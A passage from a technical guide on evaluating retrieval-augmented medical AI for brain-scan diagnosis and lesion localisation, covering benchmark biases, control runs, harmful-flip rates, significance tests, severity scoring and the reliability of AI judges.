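ROI Rethink makes a similar comparison. Its system scored 64.9 for localisation (mAP@0.3) on scans of common diseases and 33.1 on NOVA, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 55.2 and 37.0. Rarity is probably not the only reason for these gaps. The researchers trained their system on other scans from the same common-disease collections, and for each abnormal patient they chose the slice with the largest lesion area, which makes the target easier to find. Six weaker models scored higher on NOVA than on the common diseases.

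### Local cases

A hospital also needs its own cases, since published collections don't reflect its scanners, its patients or the way its doctors write requests. Including every eligible patient from a recent period prevents staff from choosing only the interesting ones. The test should use the input the system will receive in practice, such as the whole scan with the original request.

Unpublished cases have a further advantage, because neither the model's training data nor the literature search should contain them. Khoramfar and colleagues used private hospital scans partly to avoid overlap with training data. They plan to release the scans, and later models could then train on them.

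A run of consecutive patients will include few atypical ones, so the team has to add more. It must then avoid presenting the enriched set's average as the error rate in practice. Suppose retrieval causes harmful flips in 20% of difficult cases and 1% of ordinary ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the rate is 10.5%. If only 5% of the hospital's patients are difficult, the expected rate in practice is

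0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%.

The low average doesn't make the 20% acceptable, because the same small group of patients bears most of the risk. The team should report both figures. It should also withhold some local cases from the developers until the release decision, because they may otherwise adjust the system to suit those patients.

### Reference standards for diagnosis and site

Diagnosis and site need separate reference standards. Khoramfar and colleagues took the diagnosis from laboratory examination of tumour tissue. For the site, two neuroradiologists independently outlined the tumour and its swelling on every slice, then resolved their disagreements together. So an error in one standard would not carry over to the other.

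Tissue isn't available for every patient, and doctors are more likely to take a biopsy when the scan leaves them in doubt. If the team accepted only patients with a biopsy, it would exclude many ordinary cases. It can instead use the strongest evidence available for each patient and record which evidence it used. Multiple sclerosis, for example, has no single confirming test, so the standard might be that two neurologists agree on the diagnosis after a year of follow-up. The neurologists should not see the system's answer before they decide.

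The team also has to decide in advance which answers count as correct, because one disease can have several names. In *DYNAMICDX*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test from 71 published neurological cases with videos of the patients. For each case, clinical experts who had not seen any model's output listed the diagnoses they would accept.

Written information can influence the reference standard. In NOVA, the residents who drew the boxes had read the full published description of the case. Such a description helps annotators choose the relevant lesion when a scan shows several abnormalities, but it could also bias them toward the site where the disease usually occurs, which is the error the test is meant to detect.

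Li and colleagues found such influence in their own material. Clinicians with access to the case reports had described what each silent video showed. An audit split these descriptions into 286 statements and found that 34 (12%) included details a viewer could not have observed. Most concerned details such as whether a movement was involuntary, but a few were symptoms like double vision. The researchers removed the clearest examples. To limit this problem on scans, a reader can mark the lesion before learning the diagnosis and again afterwards. The team can then review every case where the mark moved.

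Two readers rarely draw identical boxes. Bercea and colleagues merged the residents' boxes in NOVA if their IoU was above 0.3. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways, that allows a shift of just over half the box's width. A model can therefore fail at an IoU threshold of 0.5 while differing from the reference no more than the residents differed from each other. If the team scores the two readers against each other, it will know how much agreement it can reasonably expect from the system.

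Boxes also work poorly for some diseases. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) left out long-standing damage from small-vessel disease because the scans had no reference boxes and the researchers could not reliably verify the site by eye. This exclusion is reasonable in a study of boxes, but it removes a common cause of white-matter lesions that doctors must distinguish from multiple sclerosis. A safety team could keep these patients and ask the system to name the affected region instead.

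### What NOVA offers and what it distorts

NOVA is a convenient starting point because it covers 281 diagnoses, with images, histories, captions and bounding boxes, which is far more variety than most hospitals could collect. In the published version, Bercea and colleagues also compare models with resident radiologists and report gaps of about 40% in describing the images and 20% in diagnosis.

NOVA's cases are unusual by design. They come from Eurorad, where doctors submit cases they think will teach something. Bercea and colleagues left the number of cases per disease uneven "to reflect real-world case frequencies", but these numbers reflect how often each disease appears in Eurorad. NOVA therefore can't show how often a system in normal use would misdiagnose a common disease as a rare one.

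Most diseases in NOVA also have very few images, about three on average. According to Alim and colleagues, diseases with three or fewer images make up 36% of the benchmark. A team can therefore measure performance on rare diseases as a group, but not on any one disease, and will seldom find both typical and atypical cases of the same disease.

Each NOVA image is a single slice that somebody chose for publication, usually because it shows the abnormality well. This makes the task easier than in a hospital, where a system has to find the right slice among dozens or hundreds. Bercea and colleagues report a score for telling normal images from abnormal ones, but they do not state how many images are normal, so NOVA is a poor test of whether a system invents lesions.

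Models may also have seen the cases in training. Li and colleagues looked for signs of this by grouping their own published cases by date. The models' average accuracy was 49% for cases published in 2022 or earlier and 25% for those from 2025 and 2026. The older cases may have been easier, since a neurologist also did better on them (47% against 38%), but the gap was larger for the models.

Retrieval added 14.1 points to accuracy on the recent cases and only 2.4 on the oldest, although the second figure has a margin of error of about 18 points. If the difference is real, retrieved literature will have less effect on a model that has already memorised the case. Tests on old teaching cases would then underestimate both the benefit and the harm of retrieval. NOVA's cases date from July 2015 onwards, so a team could sort them by publication date and check whether retrieval has less effect on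 the older ones.

### Seven comparison runs

All the runs below use the same patients, so the team can compare each patient's answers across runs. The runs are listed in the order in which they rule out explanations for an error.

| Run | What the model receives | What the run helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | The scan and history | An error that the model makes anyway |
| The same run repeated | Exactly the same input | Random variation |
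| Extra turns without retrieval | The scan, the history and more turns to reason | An effect of longer reasoning |
| Normal retrieval | The text that the system finds | Nothing yet, since this is the result to explain |
| Mismatched retrieval | Text retrieved for a different kind of case | An effect that any medical text would have |
| Equal-length unrelated text | Text of the same length on a non-medical subject | An effect of longer input |
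| Source article removed | The normal results without the paper that describes the patient | A leaked answer |

Repeating a run matters even at a temperature of zero, where the model always chooses the most probable next word. Li and colleagues reran the final step of their 71 consultations at this setting, with the same questions and test results, and accuracy changed by as much as 4.2 percentage points, or three cases. More than three answers may have changed, because changes from wrong to right cancel out changes from right to wrong.

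Suppose a team runs the system on 200 patients without retrieval. When the team repeats that run, 6 answers change from right to wrong. When it adds retrieval instead, 14 do. Retrieval then accounts for roughly 8 of those 14 changes. The team should also repeat the run with retrieval, since the added text could make the answers more variable.

Small differences in the prompt can have effects of a similar size. When Khoramfar and colleagues reworded their instructions without changing the meaning, between 3% and 28% of diagnoses changed, depending on the model and the type of scan. When they reversed the order of the slices, GPT-5.4 placed the lesion on the opposite side in up to 20.5% of cases. Repeating a run with nothing changed would show how much of this variation was random. The team can keep such effects out of the comparison by using the same prompt for every run and leaving the search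 results section empty in runs without retrieval.

GAZE's multi-turn configuration without tools is an example of the run with extra turns.

During normal retrieval, the team should save every query and result, along with the full input to the model. PubMed adds papers daily, so a search next month may return different text. The team can also replace the saved text with other text in later runs. If the system chooses its own searches, the test program can intercept each one and return the substitute text instead of the real results. This keeps the number and timing of searches closer to those in normal retrieval, though the model may search again if the results look irrelevant.

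Testing with both mismatched medical text and unrelated text helps identify why added text makes the lesion boxes worse. If abstracts about migraine make them worse and abstracts about soil chemistry don't, the medical content is the cause. If both make them equally worse, the cause is more likely to be the length of the input or a bug, such as the program dropping the scan.

Tests that use published cases need a run with the source article removed. Otherwise, the search may find the paper describing the case, and the system can copy its diagnosis. Unpublished local cases don't need this run.

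### Leaked answers and longer lists in DynamicDx

Li and colleagues did several of these runs, and their results show how easily a team could misread a gain from retrieval. In each consultation, a model saw 32 frames from the patient's video, asked about the history, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. In the runs with retrieval, a program used the model's description of the visible sign to search Europe PMC, a literature database. It extracted possible causes from the titles and abstracts and added them to the model's list. The true cause was on the model's own list in 7% to 10% of cases and on the combined list in 62% to 65%.

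The unfiltered search returned the source article for 24 of the 71 cases. Removing it hardly changed average accuracy, which went from 39.2% to 39.7%. A stricter filter also removed every record whose title or opening lines named the diagnosis. The true cause then appeared on only 50% of the lists, but accuracy stayed at 39.7%. Leaked answers therefore don't explain the gain in this study. The stricter filter requires the true diagnosis, so it is useful only in testing.

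The list itself made more of a difference. Li and colleagues tested each model with its own list alone, with that list plus causes retrieved for an unrelated case, and with that list plus causes retrieved for the right case. They cut the unrelated causes to the same length as the relevant ones. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

| Model | No list | Own list | Own list and unrelated causes | Own list and retrieved causes |
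|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 46.5% | 52.1% | 53.5% | 49.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.8% | 18.3% | 22.5% | 31.0% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 22.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 43.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 25.4% | 18.3% | 29.6% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 22.5% | 18.3% | 31.0% | 33.8% |

Qwen3.8-flash gained 15.5 points over its own list when given the retrieved causes and 12.7 points when given unrelated ones. MiniMax-M3 gained half as much from the unrelated causes as from the retrieved ones. Li and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from having a broader list, whatever is on it. A team that compared only retrieval with no retrieval would have attributed the whole gain to the literature.

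MiMo-v2.5 is a clear exception, since its gain came entirely from the retrieved causes. It is also the only model with a difference between retrieved and unrelated causes larger than the margin of error, which was about 11 to 13 points with 71 cases.

The choice of baseline affects the conclusion too. Three models did worse with their own list than with no list, so part of their later gain only made up for this loss. The prompt may have contributed to the loss, because it introduced the list as the result of a literature search and warned that most entries were wrong for the patient. When the list contained only the model's own suggestions, this warning could have led the model to reject its best guess.

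A list of unrelated diseases is still medical text and can lead a model to consider more possibilities, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. To do that, a team would need text with no diseases in it. The study also gave its models a list of causes rather than abstracts that describe where lesions occur, so the results provide little evidence about lesion boxes.

### Findings copied from other patients' reports

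*When Retrieval Hurts*, the study of chest X-ray reports, tests the effect of mismatched retrieval by comparing three conditions on the same 100 X-ray examinations. In the first, a model wrote a report from the X-ray alone. In the second, it also received the reports of the three most similar X-rays in a pool of 400, none from the same patient. In the third, it received reports that shared no abnormal findings with the patient's own.

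The researchers count a finding as unsupported if it is absent from the patient's reference report, then check whether it appears in the retrieved reports. F1 in the table combines precision and recall for the findings, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Measure | No retrieval | Normal retrieval | Mismatched retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations with any unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Examinations with an unsupported finding that also appears in the retrieved reports | 0% | 76% | 98% |
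| Agreement with the reference findings (F1) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Normal retrieval doubled the F1 score. In 55 examinations it recovered a true finding that the model had missed without retrieval. It also introduced many findings that belonged to other patients, which a test that measured only F1 would not have revealed.

The 0% in the table is true by definition, because without retrieval the model had no reports to match. To measure how often a match would happen by chance, the researchers compared the findings the model wrote without retrieval against the reports it would have received. At least one unsupported finding matched in 18% of examinations. Subtracting this leaves 58 percentage points for normal retrieval and 80 for mismatched retrieval. The check requires no new answers from the model, so any team that saves its retrieved text can run it.

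The wording is stronger evidence of copying. With normal retrieval, 95% of the generated reports contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in the retrieved reports but not in the patient's reference. None of the reports generated without retrieval did. One copied phrase was "right breast is absent", which describes another patient's surgery.

#### Normal X-rays with abnormal neighbours

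For 24 of the 28 normal X-rays, the search returned at least one abnormal report. In one of these cases, the model correctly reported no abnormality from the image alone, but added a lung lesion after ordinary retrieval and six false findings after mismatched retrieval.

The researchers attribute the abnormal matches to the search's similarity measure, which they think responds mainly to anatomy and to how the X-ray was taken, and much less to disease. But the contents of the pool may be enough to explain the result. If 28% of the pool was normal, like the test set, three reports chosen at random would all be normal only 2% of the time (0.28³). Random choice would then give about 27 of the 28 normal X-rays at least one abnormal report, so the search did slightly better than chance. If 80% of the pool were normal, three random reports would all be normal about half the time. A hospital should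 therefore run this test on the collection it will use.

#### The simulated filters

The study also simulates filters that discard some of the retrieved reports. Similarity did not predict harm, so a filter that keeps only the most similar reports may not help. When the researchers divided the examinations into four groups by similarity, from lowest to highest, the share with an unsupported finding from the retrieved reports was 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%.

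They then tried filtering by the overlap in findings, the number of findings that the patient and the retrieved report share divided by the number that appear in either. All columns of the table except the last give averages per examination.

| Filter | Reports kept | Unsupported findings left in them | True findings covered | Normal X-rays left with no abnormal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% | 4 of 28 |
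| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% | 13 of 28 |
| Overlap of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% | 28 of 28 |
| Overlap of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% | 28 of 28 |
| No findings that the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0.00 | 27% | 28 of 28 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the filter removed 61% of the unsupported findings without losing any coverage of the true ones. The researchers take this as a sign that harmful and useful text can be separated. But much of the result follows from how the filter works. A report that shares no findings with the patient has an overlap of zero, so the filter removes it, and this can't reduce coverage because the report covers none of the true findings. A normal X-ray has no findings to share, so the filter removes every abnormal report retrieved for it.

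The filter also relies on the patient's true findings, which a working system would not have. When the researchers used the findings in the model's own first report instead, coverage fell to 16%. They also did not generate new reports from the filtered text. The simulation identifies a useful property for a filter, but it doesn't show that any available filter has it or that filtering would improve the final reports.

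Other features of the study limit how far its rates apply elsewhere. The model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small general-purpose model from 2023, which missed most of the true findings in every condition. A current medical system might copy much less. The small pool of 400 made a good match less likely. The 100 examinations came from only 27 patients, so they provide less independent evidence than examinations of 100 different patients would.

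### Varying the abstracts while the image stays the same

Alim and colleagues inferred that the model follows the site that most of the abstracts name, but they did not test this, and none of these runs tests it directly. A direct test would keep the patient's scan fixed and change only the share of abstracts that name the common site. The design below is a proposal.

In one test case, a patient has a plainly visible mass in the corpus callosum. The team chooses ten abstracts and writes two versions of each that differ only in whether they place the lesions beside the ventricles or in the corpus callosum. It then runs the model with 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 of the abstracts placing the lesions beside the ventricles. The test program supplies the abstracts in random order, blocks any other search and confirms that the scan is in the input when the model draws its box. Half of the edited abstracts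 may be false, so the team must keep them out of the collection that the working system searches.

For each level, the team counts how many boxes lie beside the ventricles instead of on the mass. Comparing the counts across levels would help to distinguish between the explanations for a misplaced box.

| Boxes beside the ventricles as more abstracts name that site | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
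| Almost none at any level | The model does not follow the site in the text |
| A steady rise | Each additional abstract has some influence |
| A sharp rise at about half | The model follows the majority |
| No rise, but poor boxes at every level | Added text disrupts localisation, whatever site it names |

A run with no abstracts is the baseline. Even then, the model may place some boxes beside the ventricles, because models favour common sites without retrieval. This run is equivalent to the chance check in the chest X-ray study.

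The test also needs patients whose lesions are beside the ventricles. When all ten abstracts name the corpus callosum, a model that ignores the scan will put its box in the right place for the patient with the callosal mass but in the wrong place for a patient with lesions beside the ventricles. Suppose the abstracts are evenly divided, and the model puts 20% of its boxes beside the ventricles for patients with a callosal mass and 80% for patients with lesions beside the ventricles. The scan then accounts for a difference of 60 percentage points. If the figure for patients with a callosal mass rises from 5% to 35% as the number of abstracts naming the ventricles goes from none to ten, the text accounts for 30 points.

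The same design works for diagnosis. The team would vary how many abstracts describe ordinary multiple sclerosis and how many describe its tumour-like form, then check which diagnosis the model gives for the mass.

When a lesion is plainly visible, the box should stay in the same place at every level. A faint lesion is harder to score because the literature can legitimately change the odds of each site. For these patients, the abstracts should state how many people had lesions at each site, so the team can calculate how much the answer should change. Forty patients, five levels and three random orders of the abstracts would require 600 answers, plus the runs without abstracts.

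## Scoring the results

Suppose a safety team runs a system on 200 patients, first without retrieval and then with it. The system diagnoses 140 of them correctly without retrieval and 148 with it. If the team scored only the diagnoses, it would record a gain of four percentage points.

The team also scores the lesion boxes, counting a box as correct if its IoU with the reference is above 0.3. A run that returns no answer counts as wrong.

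| | Diagnosis | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 140 | 120 |
| Helpful flips | 28 | 10 |
| Harmful flips | 20 | 46 |
| Right with retrieval | 148 | 84 |

The number of correct diagnoses rises by eight overall, but 20 patients lose a correct diagnosis. Localisation accuracy falls from 60% to 42%. Scoring both tasks together for each patient reveals a further problem.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
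|---|---|---|
| Both right | 95 | 66 |
| Right diagnosis, wrong location | 45 | 82 |
| Wrong diagnosis, right location | 25 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 35 | 34 |

With retrieval, 82 of the 148 right diagnoses (55%) come with a misplaced box, compared with 45 of 140 (32%) without retrieval. A doctor who trusts the box because the diagnosis is right will be misled more often. The team can't work out these percentages from the separate totals for diagnoses and boxes, because with 148 right diagnoses and 84 right boxes, the number of patients with both could be anything from 32 to 84.

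### Flip rates and their denominators

The harmful flip rate is the number of harmful flips divided by the number of cases the system got right without retrieval. For diagnosis it is 20/140, or 14.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 21%. For localisation it is 46/120, or 38.3%, with an interval of about 30% to 47%.

Some published rates are calculated over all cases instead, which here would give 10% and 23%. This makes a weak system look safer. If a model were right in only 20 of 200 cases before seeing the misleading literature and got all 20 wrong afterwards, its rate would be 10% of all cases but 100% of the cases it had originally got right.

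Dividing by all cases is still right for estimating how many patients an error will reach. The hazard log's estimate of one injury a year rested on the assumption that the box would move off the lesion in 10% of patients. If the hospital's patients resembled the test set, the measured rate of 23% would raise the estimate to 2.3 injuries a year.

Studies also differ in what they count as a flip. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced a keyword search with newer methods and counted the questions for which the newer methods missed the relevant passage that the keyword search had found. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) followed language models' diagnoses in 181 cases as evidence arrived. *RAGStress* (2026) gave five models corrupted text.

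| Study | What counts as a harmful flip | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irankhah and Arif | The new search misses a passage that the old one found | Questions on which the old search succeeded | 63 of 1,600 (3.9%) for one method |
| *From Hindsight to Foresight* | A right diagnosis becomes wrong at the next step | Steps that began with a right diagnosis | 16 of 275 (5.8%) |
| *RAGStress* | Corrupted text overturns a right answer | Questions answered correctly with clean text | 25% to 72% when the corruption changed the meaning |
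| Jung and Wang | Retrieval makes a right answer wrong | Cases that were right without retrieval | 5.41% in the test on professions |

Readers can sometimes check a paper's rates against its accuracy figures. Jung and Wang's rates reproduce their overall accuracy exactly. Restrepo and colleagues give a formula that divides by the number of initially correct cases, but the 66% they report for Gemini 3 Pro equals its drop in accuracy from 0.83 to 0.17, which is a share of all cases.

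The definition of success can affect the flip rate more than the denominator does. On questions that need several passages, Irankhah and Arif found flip rates of 1.9% to 2.4% when finding any relevant passage counted as success, and 12.3% to 17.3% when the search had to find them all. A team that requires both the diagnosis and the location to be right should likewise expect a different flip rate from one that scores either alone.

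### Testing whether a change is due to chance

McNemar's test compares two runs on the same patients by using only the cases that flipped. If retrieval made no net difference, helpful and harmful flips would be equally likely. With *b* helpful and *c* harmful flips, the test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

The test statistic is (28 − 20)² / 48 = 1.33 for diagnosis and (10 − 46)² / 56 = 23.1 for localisation. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The diagnostic gain is therefore within the range expected by chance (p ≈ 0.25), but the loss in localisation is not (p ≈ 0.000002).

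The corresponding 95% intervals run from a 3-point loss to an 11-point gain for diagnosis, and from a 25-point loss to an 11-point loss for localisation. A result near zero would not show that retrieval is harmless, because 100 helpful flips and 100 harmful flips also give a statistic of zero.

When few answers flip, an exact version of the test is safer. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) used it on 50 questions about patients' hospital records, comparing a model that had no access to the records with one that could search them. Fifteen answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which gives p = 0.019. The 31 answers that did not flip did not affect the p-value.

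In the GAZE results, search gave the Qwen model about 26 more correct first diagnoses. By the same arithmetic, that gain would be significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 176 answers in total changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Alim and colleagues do not report how many did.

A box whose IoU drops from 0.31 to 0.29 counts as a harmful flip, although it has hardly moved. The team should therefore also compare the IoU values themselves. Alim and colleagues did this for their full set of tools with a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the two results within each case many times and checks how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

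### Scoring by typicality, rarity and severity

Suppose 100 of the 200 patients have a typical presentation and 100 an atypical one.

| | Right without retrieval | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Right with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, typical | 80 | 15 | 4 | 91 |
| Diagnosis, atypical | 60 | 13 | 16 | 57 |
| Localisation, typical | 65 | 9 | 6 | 68 |
| Localisation, atypical | 55 | 1 | 40 | 16 |

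Typical patients benefit on both tasks, but for atypical patients the harmful flip rate is 27% for diagnosis and 73% for localisation. This pattern is expected from a shift toward common presentations, whereas a fault that damaged all boxes equally would affect both groups.

A team should also score rare diseases separately. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested eight small open models on records of patients with genetic diseases. The models ranked the right disease first in about 40% of cases when the disease affected at least one person in 100,000, but in at most 4.6% when it affected fewer. The gap shrank to between twofold and sixfold when the researchers gave each disease equal weight, because diseases with many records dominate an average over cases. A team should report both averages. It should also define rarity by how common a disease is in the population.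 GAZE instead groups diseases by how often they appear in NOVA.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, offers a four-level severity scale based on an American scheme for classifying medication errors. An error's level depends on the harm that could follow if someone acted on it. The table below shows how the scale might apply to the diagnostic flips in the example. A helpful flip gets the level of the error it corrected.

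| Possible harm | Helpful flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|
| No plausible effect on the patient | 12 | 4 |
| No injury, or extra monitoring only | 11 | 8 |
| Temporary harm that needs treatment | 4 | 5 |
| Permanent harm, life support or death | 1 | 3 |

With retrieval, the system makes eight fewer errors overall but two more of the most serious kind. Like the overall count, a single weighted score would hide this increase, because enough trivial corrections could offset a missed lymphoma. Ghafouri assigned severity levels by fixed rules that no clinician reviewed. For example, the rules always ranked a tenfold overdose above a tenfold underdose. A hospital should have clinicians rate the severity of each error without knowing which run produced it.

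### Measuring the direction of a shift

A harmful flip shows that the answer got worse, but not that it moved toward the retrieved text. For text answers, *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) separately counts how often a model is wrong and how often it adopts the wrong answer found in corrupted text. Its controls are runs with no corruption and runs with irrelevant text.

A team can do the same for lesion boxes. Before the test, a radiologist marks on each scan the site that most of the retrieved abstracts name. The team then measures the distance from the centre of the box to that site without retrieval (*d*₀) and with it (*d*₁), and calculates

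direction score = (*d*₀ − *d*₁) / *d*₀.

If the distance falls from 60 pixels to 15, the score is 0.75, meaning the box has moved three quarters of the way to the textbook site. A negative score means the box moved away from that site. The calculation should include only patients whose abstracts name a site other than the true one, because otherwise a move toward the named site may be a correction.

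The score needs a control because boxes may move toward a common site for reasons other than the content of the abstracts. Suppose 30 of the 46 boxes lost with retrieval end up at the site named in the abstracts. With mismatched abstracts, which name other sites, only 8 of the same 46 patients have a box at that first site. The content of the abstracts best explains the difference of 22.

For diagnosis, the equivalent measure is how many harmful flips end at the disease that appears most often in the retrieved text. Some changes will remain unexplained, and putting them in an "unattributed" category is better than attributing every worse answer to the literature. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), which compared a maternal-health assistant's answers with retrieval on and off, left seven pairs unattributed. In each pair, the answer with retrieval was rated lower on at least one aspect, but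 the records did not establish that retrieval caused the difference.

### Subtracting flips between identical runs

The repeated run without retrieval gives the number of random flips, which is subtracted from the number of harmful flips seen with retrieval. If 5 of the 140 correct diagnoses and 4 of the 120 correct boxes become wrong in the repeated run, retrieval accounts for roughly 15 of the 20 harmful flips in diagnosis and 42 of the 46 in localisation. The estimate of 15 is uncertain by about 10 either way because the two counts behind it, 20 and 5, are small.

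Irankhah and Arif measured a similar background rate of losses in search. When they slightly changed one setting of the old keyword method, it no longer found the relevant passage for 20 or 23 of the 1,600 questions on which it had succeeded. Replacing the method lost the passage for between 63 and 97 questions. The slight change therefore caused between a fifth and just over a third as many losses as a new method.

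Subtracting the scores doesn't show which cases retrieval misled the system on. To find them, the team can run every case five times with retrieval and five times without it, then look for cases the system gets right at least four times without retrieval and at most once with it. These cases are the most worth tracing to a cause.

### How many cases are enough

A system can have a harmful flip rate above zero and still produce no flips in a test. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* initially correct cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of 3%, a test of 100 such cases would find no flips about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). In general, when a test finds no flips, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. A team therefore needs 300 initially correct cases without a flip to show that the rate is below 1%. If the system is right 70% of the time without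 retrieval, that means testing about 430 patients.

The limit applies to each subgroup separately. Twenty atypical lymphomas without a flip still allow a rate of 14%.

Detecting small improvements requires even larger tests. If 24% of diagnoses flip, as in the example, a team would need about 1,200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of four points. The 18-point loss in localisation was clear with only 200 patients. A moderate-sized test can therefore detect a large harm but leave a small benefit in doubt, and the team should not treat an unproven benefit as outweighing the harm.

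### Grounding, citations and correctness

In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often treat several different measures as interchangeable. These measures would give opposite results in the corpus callosum case, where the system shifts to "multiple sclerosis" and puts its box beside the ventricles.

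| Score | Comparison | Result for the shifted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The answer's claims against the retrieved text | Good |
| Citation accuracy | Each cited source against the claim it supports | Good |
| Diagnostic correctness | The diagnosis against the reference standard | Wrong |
| Localisation | The box against the reference box | Wrong |

Feto and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring grounding separately from correctness. The opposite mismatch, a right answer without support, also occurs. In a test of medical question answering, *RAG-X* (2026) classed 33.9% of responses as lucky guesses, meaning that the search had missed the answer but the model still gave a response that looked correct. The score on a standard measure of adherence to the retrieved text was 0.84 out of 1, because the measure wrongly counted these answers as supported by the text. Lucky guesses don't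 show that the search will help future patients.

Accuracy and factuality can move in opposite directions. Kim, Sohn and colleagues had experts assess a small model's answers to published clinical cases. Ordinary retrieval raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%, while factuality fell from 88.8% to 87.4%. Both changes are small, but averaging the two scores would have shown only a slight improvement and hidden the fall in factuality.

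### The reliability of AI judges

IoU can be calculated automatically, but scoring a diagnosis requires judging whether an answer such as "tumefactive demyelination" means the same as the reference diagnosis. Researchers often use another language model to judge this. Such models do well on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians in judging answers to patients' questions about surgery, with a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

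Agreement between AI judges and clinicians falls as the task needs more clinical judgement. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies and found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documents but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Disagreement among doctors explains part of the shortfall. In one benchmark, a panel of AI judges reached 0.47 agreement with clinicians, while clinicians reached 0.43 with one another.

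None of the 49 studies tested whether an AI judge rated severity accurately. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three AI judges agreed fairly well on risks from how an answer stated a dose (0.70), but poorly on risks from high-alert medicines (0.19). Clinicians should therefore check any severity levels that an AI judge assigns in a team's hazard log.

AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four of its AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on the same 50 answers. A judge may also overlook errors that it has in common with the system it scores. For example, a GPT judge may accept an error that GPT models typically make, and 36 of the studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed used judges from OpenAI's GPT family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*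 (2026) reports that small changes to a judge's instructions can make it stricter or more lenient.

#### What a judge needs to see

Ghafouri ran the most direct test of whether judges notice dangerous errors. She took 193 correct runs in a simulated health record, 137 by AI systems and 56 scripted. She then made 416 copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. Six open models judged the originals and the copies separately. The score was the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of matching originals flagged, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero.

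Judges that saw only the final answer scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged, even though they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they also saw every action, what the record returned and the system's reasoning, the average score rose to 0.75 and false alarms fell to 6%. Judges given the same case twice reached the same verdict 93.4% of the time, so inconsistency was not the main problem. The best single judge scored 0.81, and combining all six raised the score only to about 0.85 because they tended to miss the same errors.

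The judges had most trouble when a system misreported a value from the record. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judge's explanation mentioned that the value contradicted the record. The medical model MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any. Ghafouri cites work by Fox and colleagues in which judges detected content added to clinical notes but performed near chance on omissions. A judge might therefore fail to notice that lymphoma has been dropped from a list of alternative diagnoses.

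These results concern actions in health records. Matching a diagnosis to a reference is easier, but modest errors by the judge can still distort a flip count. In the 200-case example, 120 diagnoses are right in both runs. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, independently each time, it will create about six false harmful flips (120 × 0.95 × 0.05), compared with 20 real ones. If a lenient judge accepts "multiple sclerosis" as a match for the tumour-like form, it will instead hide the shift that the test is meant to find.

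*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. For a test of this size, clinicians can review all 48 diagnostic flips, along with a random sample of the answers that the judge marked the same way in both runs. They should not know which answers were produced with retrieval. They should also check the reference answers if a program wrote them, since a physician who audited ClinicalBench found 56% of its automatically generated references defective.

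### What current evaluations leave out

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of medical retrieval systems from January 2024 to May 2026. Few measured the parts of a system separately.

| Evaluation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Quality of the retrieved text, apart from the final answer | 47 of 157 (30%) |
| Grounding | 41 of 157 (26%) |
| Accuracy of citations | 12 of 157 (8%) |
| Handling of contradictory evidence | 9 of 157 (6%) |
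| Safety as a formal outcome | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| Agreement between human raters, where humans rated answers | 26 of 94 (28%) |
| Measures against bias, where an AI judge scored answers | 15 of 41 (37%) |

Only 17 studies tested a system with its intended users, in a prospective study or in normal use. Six concerned medical imaging. The review didn't count harmful flips, so it doesn't show how many studies compared the same patients with and without retrieval. A hospital that asks a supplier for evidence should request the results for each patient, because it can calculate flips from those but not from published averages.

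### Setting acceptance limits before the test

The team should write down its limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could report the gain in diagnosis and describe localisation as a secondary measure. The choice of measure can matter a lot. In ClinicalBench, Stinard's original main measure, a keyword match on 362 questions, gave a gain of 39.5 points over the model without the records. After an outside reviewer objected to Stinard's role in the scoring, Stinard changed the main measure to two other physicians' ratings of 50 questions, which gave a gain of 22 points. The change made the result more credible, and Stinard disclosed it, but a less careful researcher could have switched to a measure that gave a larger gain.

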